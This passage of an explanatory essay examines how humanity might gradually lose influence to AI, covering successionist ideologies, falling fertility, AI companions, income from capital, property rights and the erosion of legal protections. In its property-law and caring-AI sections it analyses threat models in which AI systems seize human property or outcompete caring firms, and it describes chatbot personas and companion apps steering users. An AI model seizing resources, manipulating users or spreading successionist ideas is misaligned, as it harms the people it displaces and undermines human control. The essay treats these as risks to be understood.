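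Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as something that evolves. Ideas, customs and values compete, and the ones that spread best become common. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they help the people who use them. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, at those people's expense. But even harmful ideas have always needed living people to pass them on. Communities ruined by such an idea tended to lose out to their rivals, and the idea usually disappeared with them.

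For example, the Shakers, an American Christian sect, forbade sex, so they could replace members who died only with converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the mid-19th century and have a handful today.

AI could remove this limit. If AI systems wrote sermons, answered doubters and passed the doctrine on to later systems, a sect like the Shakers could keep recruiting after its last human member had died. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of AI passing on culture in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney.

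AI could also speed up cultural change. Companies already test different versions of their content to find the most addictive, and AI could do the same with political or religious messages. People have slowly learned to distrust spam emails, but they may not learn fast enough if new kinds of manipulation keep appearing.

However, an idea stored in a computer harms nobody until it is acted on. Either people would have to accept it, or AI-run institutions that no longer needed people's agreement would have to follow it. The argument also explains why harmful ideas might stop dying out, but not why they would become popular.

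### Ideologies that welcome replacement

Successionist ideologies present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit believes they are false and dangerous, but in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he mostly tries to explain why they might spread.

He answers that they relieve distress. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. Anyone who decides that AI deserves to inherit the world can stop worrying and may even feel like a hero.

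Kulveit writes that ideas such ideologies could draw on are already circulating. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and the AI researcher Richard Sutton also compares AI to children who grow up to be their own beings. Others dwell on human cruelty, or extend arguments against racism to AI and conclude that favouring humans is a kind of bigotry. AI systems can spread these ideas too. Users can become protective of chatbot characters that claim to be conscious, which helps those characters get copied. Companies push the other way by training their assistants to seem harmless, and Kulveit considers the overall effect unclear.

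Kulveit's theory is about which views could spread, and he doesn't measure how many people hold them. People can also relieve the distress he describes in easier ways. A worried engineer can decide that the risk is low, or that it's better if responsible people build AI first, and Kulveit admits that successionism is a less common response than these.

Still, a successionist movement wouldn't need a majority if a few owners or officials controlled the machines. One reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that such people could easily afford to keep humanity alive, but argues that there are so many possible forms of successionism that at least one will probably appeal to them more than that. For example, an oligarch might prefer to run a simulation of humanity's finest moments, or to create AI systems modelled on the best people. They would then have a motive to take people's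 resources even when it earned them nothing. However, the number of possible motives is weak evidence, since an oligarch could also have many reasons to keep people alive, such as affection, religion or having children.

### Would people reject harmful ideas?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives two reasons to expect culture to keep serving people's interests. First, if people still have most of the money, their spending will decide which films, companions and advisers sell, even if AI makes all of them. Second, people who consume harmful culture will visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who are flourishing. An ideology that recommended human extinction would also have to overcome people's strong instinct to stay alive.

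Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what customers want, so money gives them less control than it seems to. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but influence what Elon Musk thinks. The critic answered that Musk had probably lost some power because of ideas that were bad for him, and that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. Another participant doubted that ownership would help much, because people already produce clickbait for gain and might own shares in companies whose AI systems competed to produce the most effective clickbait.

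A commenter compared this with the French court before the Revolution, where aristocrats read Voltaire despite his hostility to them because hardly anyone on their side was as witty. AI could make witty content so cheap to produce that pro-human groups with 1% of the funding could be about as engaging as opponents with the other 99%. People could then choose whichever message they preferred, but only if companies still let them see both.

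When an idea quickly hurts the people who believe it, others can see the harm and avoid the idea. This defence is much weaker against ideas that lead people to have fewer children, because the harm to humanity appears only over generations. A childless couple may be richer, better rested and just as happy as their neighbours with children, so people who copy success might well copy them.

### How quickly a population can shrink

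A population replaces itself if women have slightly more than two children each on average. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global average at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued in August 2026 that the world has probably fallen below replacement. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate that fertility is at most 2.19 and that replacement is about 2.20, because many countries still have high mortality. They acknowledge that the gap could be measurement error. They expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084.

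The decline has spread beyond rich countries. In 2025 the fertility rate was 0.87 births per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico. AI can't be the main cause, because births had been falling for decades before chatbots existed.

At one child per woman, each generation is a little less than half the size of the last. If replacement is 2.1 and a generation lasts 30 years, a population of 8 billion would fall to about 1,000 in roughly 640 years. Geruso and Spears (2023) make a more detailed projection in *With a Whimper*. They assume that the world follows the UN's forecast until 2100 and then settles at a fertility rate that is already common somewhere. The table shows when they project that annual births, now about 130 million, would fall below 10 million. The last column applies the simple calculation to each rate, starting today.

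| Children per woman | Where this was the rate in their data | Births fall below 10 million a year | Years for 8 billion people to become 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2660 | 3,090 |
| 1.66 | United States | 2445 | 2,030 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2345 | 1,420 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2280 | 850 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2270 | 640 |

Geruso and Spears worry that a much smaller population would be easier for some other disaster to wipe out, and that it would have too few scientists and specialised workers to keep a complex economy going. They don't expect the decline itself to continue until nobody is left. The shortage of workers matters less if AI does the research and runs the factories. A smaller population would still be more vulnerable to disaster, since an epidemic that spared one person in a million would leave 8,000 survivors out of 8 billion but only 10 out of 10 million.

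This route is far slower than the others. An economy that doubled every few years would transform the planet long before low fertility alone emptied it of people.

### AI companions and family life

AI could speed up the decline if people preferred artificial partners to human ones. *Secret Soulmates*, a 2026 report by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly used chatbots that simulate a romantic partner, though the Wheatley Institute warns that an exact figure is hard to establish. It cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 used an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least once a month.

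An earlier survey by the Institute for Family Studies found much lower figures. It covered 2,000 Americans under 40, according to *Some Young Adults Think AI Partners Can Replace Romance* (2025). The institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* reports that among those who were neither married nor living with a partner, fewer than 1% had an AI partner and only 7% were open to the idea. The surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, so the difference doesn't prove that use has risen sharply. For example, someone might chat with a romantic bot every week without thinking of it as a partner.

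The Institute for Family Studies also reports that frequent users in the 2026 survey had less stable relationships and communicated less well with their partners. Companions may have caused this, but people in unhappy relationships may also be more likely to seek them out. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations or show whether companions reduce births. To test whether companions harm relationships, researchers could randomly give some people access to one and follow them and a comparison group for years.

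Even a large effect on partnership would leave much of the decline unexplained. Geruso and Spears find that childlessness accounts for only 38% of the fall in lifetime births in the advanced economies they studied, and the rest comes from parents having smaller families. If AI companions stopped 15% of would-be mothers from having any children and changed nothing else, the US fertility rate would drop from 1.66 to about 1.4. That is below the European rate in the table, but it would not bring the country anywhere near extinction.

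### What could stop the decline

Some groups have many more children than others, and if their children do the same, they make up a growing share of the population. Suppose a group of 400,000 people, about the number of Amish in North America, has six children per woman and 85% of the children stay. It would grow 2.4-fold each generation and reach 8 billion in about 335 years. If the same share stayed but women had fewer than about 2.5 children each, the group would shrink.

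Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) show in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a small change in how many children stay in a high-fertility group can decide whether a population grows or declines. In their example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average and other women have 0.33. 80% of the group's children stay in it, and 25% of everyone else's children join. The population still declines, and their equations imply an eventual rate of about 1.3% a generation. If 82% of the group's children stayed, the population would grow.

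High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues examined 48 mostly developing countries and found fertility falling in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence, and found that fertility fell in every group. Geruso and Spears add that a small community may struggle to maintain its discipline if it grows to hundreds of millions of members. These are good reasons to doubt that such groups will soon reverse the world's decline. But to prevent extinction, only one group needs to stop shrinking, and it can remain small.

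Governments have had little success in raising births. The average number of children women have over their lives has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with reliable records, and has not since risen above 2 in any of them. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) explains that incentives can greatly change births in a given year while barely changing lifetime totals, since parents may simply have the same number of children earlier. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). Singapore's fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025.

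A much richer economy could afford far more generous support for parents than any government has tried. It might also remove some obstacles to large families. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that these obstacles include long education and demanding careers, though they call this speculative. People who lost their jobs to AI would have more time for children, provided they had an income. AI might even supply the artificial wombs and robot nannies that Geruso and Spears mention as an optimist's hope.

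But governments would need a reason to pay for all this. Weil (2024) notes in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* that China introduced new birth-support policies in 2024 and Russia banned "child-free propaganda". Governments that depend on workers, taxpayers and soldiers have practical reasons to want more babies. If machines did the work and the fighting, fewer births might only save governments money.

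Longer lives would slow the decline but might not stop it. At one child per woman, living to 160 instead of 80 would delay the fall to 1,000 people by about 85 years if people still had children at 30. Having them at 60 would double the time it took, to about 1,280 years. If medicine ended ageing altogether and accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the fall would take nearly 32,000 years even if nobody had another child. Disempowered people would benefit only if they could get the treatment.

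*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that long lives would also slow cultural change, which often happens because older generations die. One reply points out that old people usually lose their cultural influence well before they die, when they stop working and fall out of touch.

### A decline people choose and one they are steered into

If people freely decided to have smaller families, a falling population would not be evidence that they had lost influence. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* attributes low fertility to "shifting priorities", with parenthood mattering less to adults than it used to, and argues that short-term changes in income and prices can't explain the decline. A woman who would rather study or travel than have a third child may have more control over her life than her grandmother did.

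It's harder to say the same if a company's AI changed her mind to keep her as a customer. A company that charges monthly for a companion app has a financial reason to keep users single, or at least at home in the evening, even if nobody there cares about the birth rate. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reports that, among the AI companion users identified in a YouGov survey of 4,268 American internet users, 31% had used the bot to explore major family matters, such as whether to have children or where to live. This doesn't mean that the bots discouraged them from having children, and some may have encouraged it.

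Culture has always shaped what people want, so no one decides whether to have children entirely free of influence. But advice that a person would still accept after learning how it was produced is different from advice that works only while she doesn't know. It also matters whether she can get a second opinion from someone who doesn't profit from her decision. Governments can impose rules while they still answer to people. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were about to disable custom humanlike agents.

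Even if every couple freely chooses how many children to have, the population may shrink further than anyone wants, because no couple controls the average. If people still ran their own institutions, they could notice that humanity was shrinking too far and try new policies, even when only a billion or a hundred million people were left. People who had lost that influence would have to rely on enough families wanting more children and being able to feed and house them.

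## The case that powerless humans would live in comfort

A retired teacher does no paid work and has little say in how the economy runs, yet she may live comfortably on her pension for thirty years. Many sceptics think humanity could end up in a similar position, owning the machines and collecting the profits. Supporting everyone would cost very little in an economy many times larger than today's. AI systems might uphold property law because they relied on it themselves, and some might have human wellbeing as a goal.

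Any one of these supports might be enough, so someone who predicts that powerless people will end up destitute has to explain why all four would fail. But two of them conflict, because AI systems have their own stake in property law only if they own property, and people collect the most from AI when it owns none.

### Income from ownership

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could live comfortably off the capital they own, even if AI did all the work. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital. If they did earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running an AI system, because companies could quickly make more chips whenever an AI worker earned more than that. If wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, since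 AI advisers could invest for them.

Economic theory supports part of this case. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* reports that Restrepo's finding that labour's share of income falls towards zero holds in every standard model if automation goes far enough. The rest of the income goes to the owners of the machines. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that rich people now find it surprisingly hard to turn money into labour, especially talented labour. If AI supplied the talent, owners could rent as much of it as they could afford.

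A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that the argument about wages would also imply that monkeys have nothing to fear from people, because people would multiply until each had only enough to live on. The critic replied that AI systems on such wages couldn't save or spend freely, so industry would still produce what human owners wanted, whereas nobody runs any part of the human economy for monkeys. But firms often earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference, and some gain lasting advantages from their size. An AI-run firm could do the same, and it could record spending on whatever its AI systems wanted as a business cost, which would make that spending hard to tax.

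The argument also assumes that every AI system has a human owner. Mowshowitz expects many systems to have no owner, because some people will choose to set theirs free.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) argues that people's share of wealth would shrink even if they started with all of it. Most new wealth would come from new kinds of assets and from firms that don't exist yet, and no investor can buy a piece of every start-up. Owners also can't charge the full value of what they supply. For example, a landowner might rent a site to an AI firm for $100,000 a year without knowing that the firm can earn $1 million there. If the firm can hold property, it keeps the difference and invests it. Shareholders have a similar problem with managers, who know far more about the business.

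Small losses of this kind add up. In the table, people begin with all the world's wealth, and the economy doubles seven times, to 128 times its original size.

| Part of their share that people keep at each doubling | Their share at the end | Their wealth at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 119 times |
| 90% | 48% | 61 times |
| 50% | 0.8% | the same |

Beren guesses that established owners today keep less than half. But if newcomers take only newly created wealth, the worst case is the last row, where people's share halves each time the economy doubles and they stay exactly as rich as they began. They would become poorer only if they spent their capital or lost it to somebody. Beren accepts that almost everyone could live in great abundance while humanity's share shrank towards zero, so the essay's argument is mainly about influence.

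Some of Kulveit's supporters think ordinary people would miss out on most of the growth. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter replied that the same rules would keep out most AI systems too. If so, the gains would go to well-connected people rather than to AI, and ownership would do little to protect everyone else.

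### What aristocrats and kings kept

Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy and the monarchy as owners who lost out, and Beren explains the aristocrats' decline in more detail. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners knew roughly what each farm could yield, and their tenants had few other ways to make a living. Landowners could therefore charge nearly everything a tenant produced beyond his own needs. They knew much less about what a factory could earn on the same land. Industrialists often started with a small loan, reinvested their profits and overtook the landowners within a few generations, even though the landowners had begun with most of the capital and political power.

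*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Beren's comparison more hopefully, imagining people as an aristocracy that comes to share power with AI peacefully, to the benefit of both. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after they lost their influence. But they had choices that people in a fully automated economy would lack. A lord's younger son could become a lawyer or an army officer, and a lord in debt could marry a manufacturer's daughter.

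Kings are an even clearer case of comfort without control. Kulveit gives the example of the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in His Majesty's name. When its predecessors began in about the 13th century, the king had a real say over customs duties and could spend the money, but today he has neither power.

The British monarch's income shows how such an arrangement can work. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed payment. The government now pays the monarch a grant based on a percentage of the profits from those lands. When leases for offshore wind farms made the lands much more profitable, the government cut the percentage from 25% to 12%. Most of the extra profit went to the Treasury, but the grant still rose, to £132 million in 2025–26. However, the government made that decision, and a less friendly government could cut the percentage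 much further.

### People who own little

In a January 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett compared future people to today's retirees, who live on savings, investments and government support instead of wages. People could own land, businesses and shares, so they would still have something to trade with AI even if nobody wanted their labour.

Most people own very little, though. The poorer half of humanity has about 2% of the world's wealth. If all income came from capital and this share never changed, the poorer half would receive 2% of everything the economy produced. At today's output, that is about $570 a year each. In an economy 100 times as large, it would be $57,000. On average, even the poorer half could eventually live well on what they own. But some of them own nothing, and they would receive nothing however much the economy grew.

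The share might not stay the same, either. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that it would, because everyone would have about equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, instead expect wealth to become ever more unequal, until the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors own nearly all of it. It is easier to be patient if you are already rich. Suppose everyone earns 18% a year on their wealth, but a poor family spends 10% of its wealth each year on living costs. After 28 years the family is almost nine times as rich, but the economy has grown about a hundredfold, so the family's share has shrunk to about a twelfth of what it was.

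People with too little capital would need transfers. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, reports that Trammell and Patel see a global progressive tax on capital as almost the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. Preventing poverty would take a much smaller tax. Whether a rich but powerless life is good enough is a separate question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing while other people owned galaxies. But he also points out that people with neither capital nor leverage would live on charity from the state or from private owners.

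Duvenaud told Wiblin that powerless people would be like baby birds cheeping for food, because whatever one person got would leave less for the others. A government with a fixed budget would have to decide whose way of life deserved more support, so each group would have a reason to argue that the others deserved less. Duvenaud admits that people could also campaign together for a bigger budget.

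*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a government could make people less dependent on such decisions by using taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money that they must invest, spending only the returns. At a return of 5%, an income of $20,000 a year requires $400,000 per person, or about $3,300 trillion for everyone alive. That is 28 years of the world's present output, but only 28% of one year's output in an economy 100 times as large. A later government could stop a yearly benefit by leaving it out of the budget, but it would have to confiscate property to stop this income.

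Confiscation would also do more harm than it does now. As a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts it, someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. Today's pensioners have some protection because they vote, and because most workers have elderly parents and expect to be old themselves. If all humans lived like pensioners, the workers would be machines, which don't have elderly parents or expect to grow old.

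### The cost of supporting everyone

Giving 8.2 billion people $20,000 a year each would cost $164 trillion. The world economy produced about $117 trillion in 2025, so this is unaffordable today. If the economy grew by 18% a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, it would be ten times as large after about 14 years and 100 times as large after 28. The middle column of the table shows how quickly the burden would shrink.

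| Size of the economy | Cost as a share of output, at today's prices | Cost if the prices of scarce inputs rise in step with the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 140% | 140% |
| 10 times | 14% | 27% |
| 100 times | 1.4% | 15% |
| 1,000 times | 0.14% | 14% |

The last column assumes that a tenth of each person's $20,000 is spent on land, energy and other scarce inputs. In Korinek's simplest model, the price of land rises as fast as output. If the prices of the other scarce inputs did too, the cost would never fall below 14%, however large the economy became. People would then be cheap to support only if they could live on much less land and energy, for example in tall buildings supplied by more efficient farms.

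People need very little energy compared with what the Sun produces. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, and all of humanity on about 800 gigawatts. Growing food takes far more sunlight than that, and crops now cover about 3% of the Earth's surface. But the whole Earth receives only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output.

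Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default, denies that people would be safe just because sparing them would take a tiny fraction of an AI's resources. He compares such an AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who at the time had $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, but Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. He could easily spend the money "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky thinks nearly everything depends on that condition.

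He also rejects the idea that people could earn their sunlight through trade. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But his argument assumes that the workers in both countries stay alive, and it doesn't guarantee that their work is worth more than the land and sunlight they need to survive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many owners decided that the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

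The Arnault comparison is less convincing for gradual disempowerment than for the takeover Yudkowsky has in mind. If AI systems obey human owners, the owners decide whether to pay, and Arnault might well give up $77 if eight billion lives depended on it. Governments can also make him pay through taxes.

Still, rich people often don't help others even when it would cost them little. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them an extra dollar a day would take about $290 billion a year, or 0.25% of the world's output, plus delivery costs. Rich countries spend about a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and other support, mostly for their own residents. Governments spend heavily on people they feel responsible for, or who can vote them out, and neglect others they could help for much less. The low cost of supporting humanity matters a great deal,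 but only if whoever controls the money cares about people at least slightly.

### A shared interest in property law

AI systems might leave people's property alone even if they didn't care about people. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, makes this case to Filan (2026) in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, refuse work, and own land or shares. They would then be reluctant to rob people, because doing so would undermine the property rights they depended on themselves. In a similar proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, people are protected because AI systems still want to hire them, for example to maintain data centres. People would lose that protection once robots could do the maintenance, whereas in Assadi's version they could live entirely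 on their investments.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at roughly a trillion dollars. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and Alaska couldn't defeat them in a war. He answers that everyone else would realise they might be next and have less reason to work or invest. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work they needed. The collapse is weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems took property from people who produced nothing.

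Filan's main objection is that AI systems could keep the benefits of property law for themselves by adopting a rule that protects only owners who produce something, which would exclude people. Assadi replies that today's productive AI system will one day be obsolete too. Suppose there are three kinds of AI system, and the two strongest take everything from people because people are useless. The weakest will expect the same treatment once newer systems can do its work, so it has a reason to oppose the rule from the start.

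This reply assumes that AI keeps improving and that older systems can't keep up. If AI systems can upgrade themselves indefinitely, none of them need fear becoming useless. Assadi asks why people couldn't upgrade themselves too. Filan thinks upgrading would be easier for AI, since engineers can record how they trained a system and examine each of its artificial neurons.

AI systems could also seize property only from humans, rather than from all useless owners, so that no AI system would expect to lose its own. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, and many lost their farms and businesses, while other Americans went on buying and selling property much as before. Mowshowitz says such selective seizure has been common when a group had little power but a large share of the wealth.

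As people's share of wealth shrinks, they lose influence, but AI systems also have less to gain by taking what they have. Suppose people own 10% of all wealth, and AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each AI system becomes about 11% richer. If taking part adds more than a 10% chance that it will later lose everything in the same way, it does better on average to leave people alone. If people own only 1%, an added risk of just over 1% is enough to deter it. This argument holds only if the AI systems share the proceeds widely, since a small group could gain far more by keeping everything for itself.

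AI systems would also have to organise the seizure. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes in his earlier essay, argues that any individual today is almost helpless against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. Cowen expects rival AI systems to keep one another in check indefinitely. Mowshowitz replies that this rivalry would leave nobody in charge who could stop competition from using up what people need. If he is right, property law could fail to protect people even if AI systems never united against them.

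Letting AI systems own property also makes it easier for people to lose their share of capital. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to earn the best returns and eventually hold nearly all the capital, even if the law continued to protect what people had. Banning AI systems from owning property would avoid this, but they would then find it hard to trade and would not benefit from property law. The human "reservation" that Korinek and Stiglitz propose would be a compromise, though someone would still have to enforce it.

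### AI systems that care about people

An intent-aligned AI system may still evict a family if its user, the landlord, wants it to. Care from AI systems can keep people safe only if the systems' owners want everyone to do well, or if the systems have some concern for people that their owners can't simply switch off.

Preventing a loss of influence altogether would probably require very well-aligned AI. Kulveit thinks obedient AI wouldn't be enough, unless it did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Keeping people alive is a much easier goal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could simply demand that AI systems keep them alive, and that decently aligned systems would comply.

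If supporting people took few resources, an AI system that cared even a little about their comfort could do a lot for them, but it would have to care about that in particular. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random projects, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them, and would almost certainly not fund any particular one. An AI system with random goals would be just as unlikely to use any resources for human comfort. Developers don't choose goals at random, however. They train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, which could produce at least some concern for people. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to produce such concern reliably.

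Even a kind AI system might not keep people in comfort. One that aimed for as much happiness as possible might prefer digital beings to people, as the government does in Duvenaud's story of the acre. To keep people in comfort, the system would have to care about those who already exist and respect what they want for themselves.

Competition might eliminate AI systems that care about people, but this could take a long time. Suppose some firms spend 1.4% of their output on supporting people and reinvest the rest, while their rivals reinvest everything and grow by 18% a year. The firms that support people grow by about 17.7% a year, and their size relative to their rivals takes more than 300 years to halve. If support costs 30% of their output, as it might while the economy is still small, their relative size halves in about 15 years. These firms would therefore be most at risk in the early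 years, when people had only recently lost their jobs and most needed the help.

AI-run institutions that care about people could feed everyone even if other institutions didn't care. If the caring institutions made up a tenth of a world economy 100 times the size of today's, they could give everyone $20,000 a year, at today's prices, with 14% of their output. Protecting people from harm would be harder, because the others could still overheat the planet or bid up the price of land. The caring institutions would have to restrain them or reach an agreement with them.

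One of Kulveit's co-authors, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, wrote that even AI representatives fully aligned with individual people might not solve such collective problems, but wasn't certain. The co-author thinks this depends on whether the problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. If several neighbouring governments were in an arms race and each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might rush to commit to threats before their rivals could.

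## How legal and political protections could wear away over time

Property rights, pensions and caring AI systems could keep people comfortable after they lose influence, but only while those protections last. A protection can look very safe in any one year and still be unlikely to survive for centuries. If one failed, people without influence might be unable to repair or replace it.

### Small risks over long periods

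The hazard rate, *h*, is the probability that a protection fails in a given year if it has lasted until then. If *h* stays constant, the protection survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. At 1% a year, a protection has a 37% chance of lasting a century. At 0.1%, that chance rises to 90%, which might satisfy someone thinking only of her own lifetime, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is only 37%.

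Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks what it would take for something such as a computer file or a civilisation to last for ever. If the yearly risk of destruction stays constant, however small it is, the chance of lasting for ever is zero. For the chance to be above zero, the risk must keep falling fast enough that the risks for all future years add up to a finite total.

Suppose the hazard in year *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), so that it is one half in the first year, one third in the second and one quarter in the third. The chance of surviving three years is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is 1/4. The chance of surviving *T* years is 1/(*T* + 1), which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. If the hazard is 1/(*t* + 1)<sup>2</sup> instead, the chance of surviving three years is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, or about 63%. The chance of surviving *T* years is then (*T* + 2)/(2*T* + 2), which stays above one half.

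| Hazard in year *t* | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/(*t* + 1)<sup>2</sup> | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

Statisticians call the probability of never failing the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021). A protection with a cure fraction of one half has an even chance of eventually failing, but people whose protection survives the early years can be fairly confident that it will last.

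The hazard could also rise over time. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the risk of extinction is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to the risk every year. This is an assumption about extinction, but the risk of people losing their protections might rise in a similar way if a growing machine economy kept finding more valuable uses for their land. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and rose by 0.1 percentage points each year, the chance that the protections survived would fall to 37% after about 44 years, compared with 1,000 years if the hazard stayed constant.

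Having several protections helps a great deal if someone repairs them when they fail. Suppose a family has a land title, a state income and a private fund. Each has a 10% chance of failing each year, independently of the others, and the family can restore whatever fails before the next year. It then loses everything only if all three fail in the same year, so it has a 95% chance of avoiding that for 50 years. If it can't restore anything, it has a 1.5% chance of having at least one protection left after 50 years.

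Eubanks makes a similar calculation for computer files. Someone who adds one backup drive every year and replaces any that break has a 29% chance of keeping the data forever, even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year. But a constant risk of something destroying all the drives at once, such as a comet, brings the chance back to zero. For the family, that shared risk might be that a government cancels the title, the income and the fund with one law.

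### A faster clock

Legal and political protections fail through events such as budgets, lawsuits and changes of government, and AI-run institutions could fit many more of these events into each year. If institutions changed 100 times faster, a decade would contain as much political change as 1,000 years at the ordinary pace. A protection with a 0.1% chance of failing in each year at the ordinary pace would then have only a 37% chance of surviving the decade.

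The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan have argued about a version of this. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says he expects ems typically to run at 1,000 times human speed and their era to last perhaps only a year or two. He thinks it is reasonable to hope that humans could live as retirees, protected by the kind of shared interest in property law that Assadi describes.

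Caplan objected, in an exchange on Econlib, that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations of ems a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and each generation lasted 25 years of their time, there would be 40 generations a year, and the chance would be 18%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the age of ems. Caplan considers the scenario very unlikely, but his argument applies to any economy in which institutions change much faster than people do.

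Some hazards, such as droughts, would not become more frequent, and a country could keep holding elections every four years. But slow human procedures might be little use against fast-moving institutions. If a family's appeal took two years, the courts and agencies involved could go through 200 years' worth of change before the verdict, and the law the family had relied on might no longer exist.

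Faster political change does not make legal and political protections less likely to last if institutions also mature faster. If the chance that protections fail during the *t*th year's worth of political change is 1/(*t* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, their chance of lasting forever is one half at any speed, and the dangerous early years pass sooner. Speed is a much bigger problem if the chance of failure stays constant with each year's worth of change.

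### How a protection wears away

Legal protections often lose their value gradually. The United States' treatment of Native American land is a well-documented example. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the government divided reservations into plots for individuals and families. It was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it and states couldn't tax it. *Allotment and Assimilation* (Crepelle, 2025) attributes the Act to Congress's "newly discovered plenary power" over tribes. Congress could therefore change the terms of the trust without the owners' agreement.

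Congress soon began to make exceptions, which Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* lists:

- In 1891 it allowed owners to lease out their plots if they couldn't farm them because of age or disability, and in 1900 it added mere "inability".
- In 1902 it let adult heirs sell land they had inherited.
- In 1906 it let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he considered "competent".
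- In 1907 it let "non-competent" owners sell too, on the Secretary's terms.
- In 1908 it gave the Secretary more power to sell the land of owners who had died.

Each change could pass for a sensible response to a practical problem. Together, they allowed land to leave the trust whether or not officials thought its owner was competent.

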